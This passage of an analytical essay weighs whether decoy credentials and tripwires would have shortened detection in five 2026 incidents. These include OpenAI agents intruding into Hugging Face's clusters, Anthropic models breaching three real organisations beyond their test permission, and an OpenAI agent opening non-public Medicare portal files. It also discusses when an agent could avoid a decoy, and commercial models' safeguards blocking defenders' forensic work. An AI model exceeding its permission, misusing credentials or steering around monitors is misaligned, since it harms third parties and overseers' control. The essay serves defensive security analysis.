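We can only infer whether a decoy would have caught this thief. METR suspects that the thief was collecting model keys wherever they could be found, and someone doing that has a reason to test every key. The thief also kept access to the machine, which would have left more time to find a decoy. However, the stolen key was a working key that METR's own agents were using, and the thief could have taken it without ever seeing a fake one in another file.

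Even a slow response to a decoy would have saved most of the credits. $600,000 spread evenly over three weeks is about $29,000 a day. If a decoy had gone off on the first day and someone had revoked the real key a day later, only around a twentieth of the total would have been lost.

After METR traced the usage to a researcher's personal cloud machine, it revoked all of that researcher's access, preserved a copy of the machine and replaced every credential on it. It has since added spending alerts where possible, begun monitoring for unusual key use and worked to remove uninformative alerts. A spending alert needs no decoy and is well suited to detecting this kind of theft, but a thief who uses the key sparingly could stay below the threshold.

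METR learned of a second campaign in May from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring. Attackers were using agents to probe its public systems, so METR switched off nearly all its public-facing services, as well as internal access to sensitive data. During the same period, an independent researcher reported a flaw that METR's monitoring had not flagged and that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

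### A weekend inside Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents misused cloud and cluster credentials in their July intrusion into Hugging Face. A cluster is a group of machines that run a company's software together. The agents reached several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

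Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security records, and several signals taken together revealed the break-in. This was a behaviour monitor, not a tripwire. The "decoy activity" mentioned in Hugging Face's disclosure seems to mean misleading actions by the attacker, not a trap set by the company.

The detection delay depends on when the attack is counted as starting. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or roughly four and a half days. But the first stage took place on other organisations' systems. Hugging Face says the intrusion into its own infrastructure lasted about two and a half days, in a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical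 timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If detection ended the intrusion, Hugging Face took roughly that long to detect it.

Much of this time fell on a weekend. Afterwards, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that an earlier signal may have gone unread for a while, although the company doesn't say so. If that happened, an alarm from a decoy might have been delayed too.

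The agents would probably have come across a fake cloud credential if one had been planted. They were collecting credentials and moving between several clusters, so they needed new access more than once, and each search was another chance to pick up a fake. This is again an inference, because they may have found working credentials first. There were also fewer separate chances to touch a decoy than the 17,600 actions might suggest.

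Hugging Face also used AI to investigate, running analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside its systems. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. This advice also applies to companies that rely on tripwires, since someone still has to work out what the intruder did after the alarm.

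OpenAI, which was running the agents, stopped the evaluation on 20 July, four days after the victim, Hugging Face, had published its disclosure.

### Breaches that the victims missed

In the fourth case, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its models' runs and found that the models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Such tests give a model permission to attack, and the models misused it on systems outside the tests. When Anthropic reported the breaches, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

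The evidence was in the transcripts from the start, but detection was delayed because no one looked sooner. METR ran a similar search after other developers' incidents raised concern. Its initial scan found no evidence that agents in its evaluations had hacked third parties.

Anthropic's own honeytokens might not have helped here, because an inference hook's list would not include a real organisation's credentials. An alarm on any connection from the test to an outside address would be a more suitable tripwire, provided the test has no legitimate need for such connections. The three organisations could also have planted their own decoys, though it is unknown whether the models would have touched them. If they had, an alarm would have revealed an unfamiliar visitor but not necessarily identified it as Anthropic.

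In the fifth case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August, between 32 and 91 days later, depending on the exact dates.

A fake record or document among the non-public files could have raised an alarm as soon as the agent opened it. This is an inference. The agent would have opened the decoy if it was opening everything it could reach, but it could have left the decoy alone if it wanted one particular file.

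An alarm at the portal would also have gone to the portal's operator, not to OpenAI. In the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Medicare cases, one organisation ran the agent and another owned the systems it entered. The owner can see that something touched a decoy but may not know whose agent it was. The developer, who can see the agent's actions, may not know that the system it entered is real or private. The owner's decoy therefore shortens the whole delay only if the owner can find the developer or cut the agent off without the developer's help.

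### Five delays

| Case | Misused identity or permission | Who noticed, and how | Delay | Decoy on the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX campaigns | Stolen model keys | Amazon, from requests to its decoys | At most 41 days from the first capture; start of the campaigns unknown | Yes, Amazon's |
| METR | Stolen key for public models | METR, from a rise in usage | About three weeks | None mentioned; a fake key might have caught the thief (inference) |
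| Hugging Face | Cloud and cluster credentials | Hugging Face, from AI-assisted review of security records | About two and a half days, if detection ended the intrusion | None mentioned; a fake credential probably would have been (inference) |
| Anthropic's tests | Freedom to attack in a test | Anthropic, from transcripts | Found in a later search; two victims had noticed nothing | Unknown; an alarm on outside connections might have worked (inference) |
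| Medicare portal | Access to non-public files | OpenAI learned of it in August | 32 to 91 days | Unknown; a fake file might have been (inference) |

Decoys caught one in five of the cases in this table, but that isn't their detection rate for all misuse, because the table includes only public cases and misuse that nobody has found can't become public. For example, the two organisations in the Anthropic case would have had nothing to report if Anthropic hadn't contacted them.

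News coverage can also understate how often decoys work. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies with decoys suffer an intrusion. In 60 cases, the decoy triggers an early alert, the company suspends the identity, and there is no serious harm to announce. In the other 40, the decoy misses the intrusion, and ten of these later make the news. A reader who saw only those ten would conclude that decoys catch nothing, even though they caught 60% of the intrusions.

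The rate should also cover only places that had a tripwire. METR and Hugging Face mention none, so their cases can't count as failures of decoys. It is unclear whether the Anthropic and Medicare victims had any.

The number of cases depends on how one counts. The ARTEX case fills one row but involves hundreds of named targets, while the Anthropic case involves three organisations. Most ARTEX users may also never have touched Amazon's decoys. According to the FBI's alert, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, and the security company CrowdStrike attributes breaches of about 140 targets in 11 days to a single group. Nobody has published the share of these operations that touched a MadPot sensor.

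The delays can't be averaged either, because they are measured from different events: a first captured request at Amazon, the theft of a key at METR, and entry into the company's own systems at Hugging Face. All five cases involve AI developers, AI services or organisations that work closely with them. An ordinary company whose agent misuses a service account may have neither the logs to detect it nor a reason to publish what it finds.
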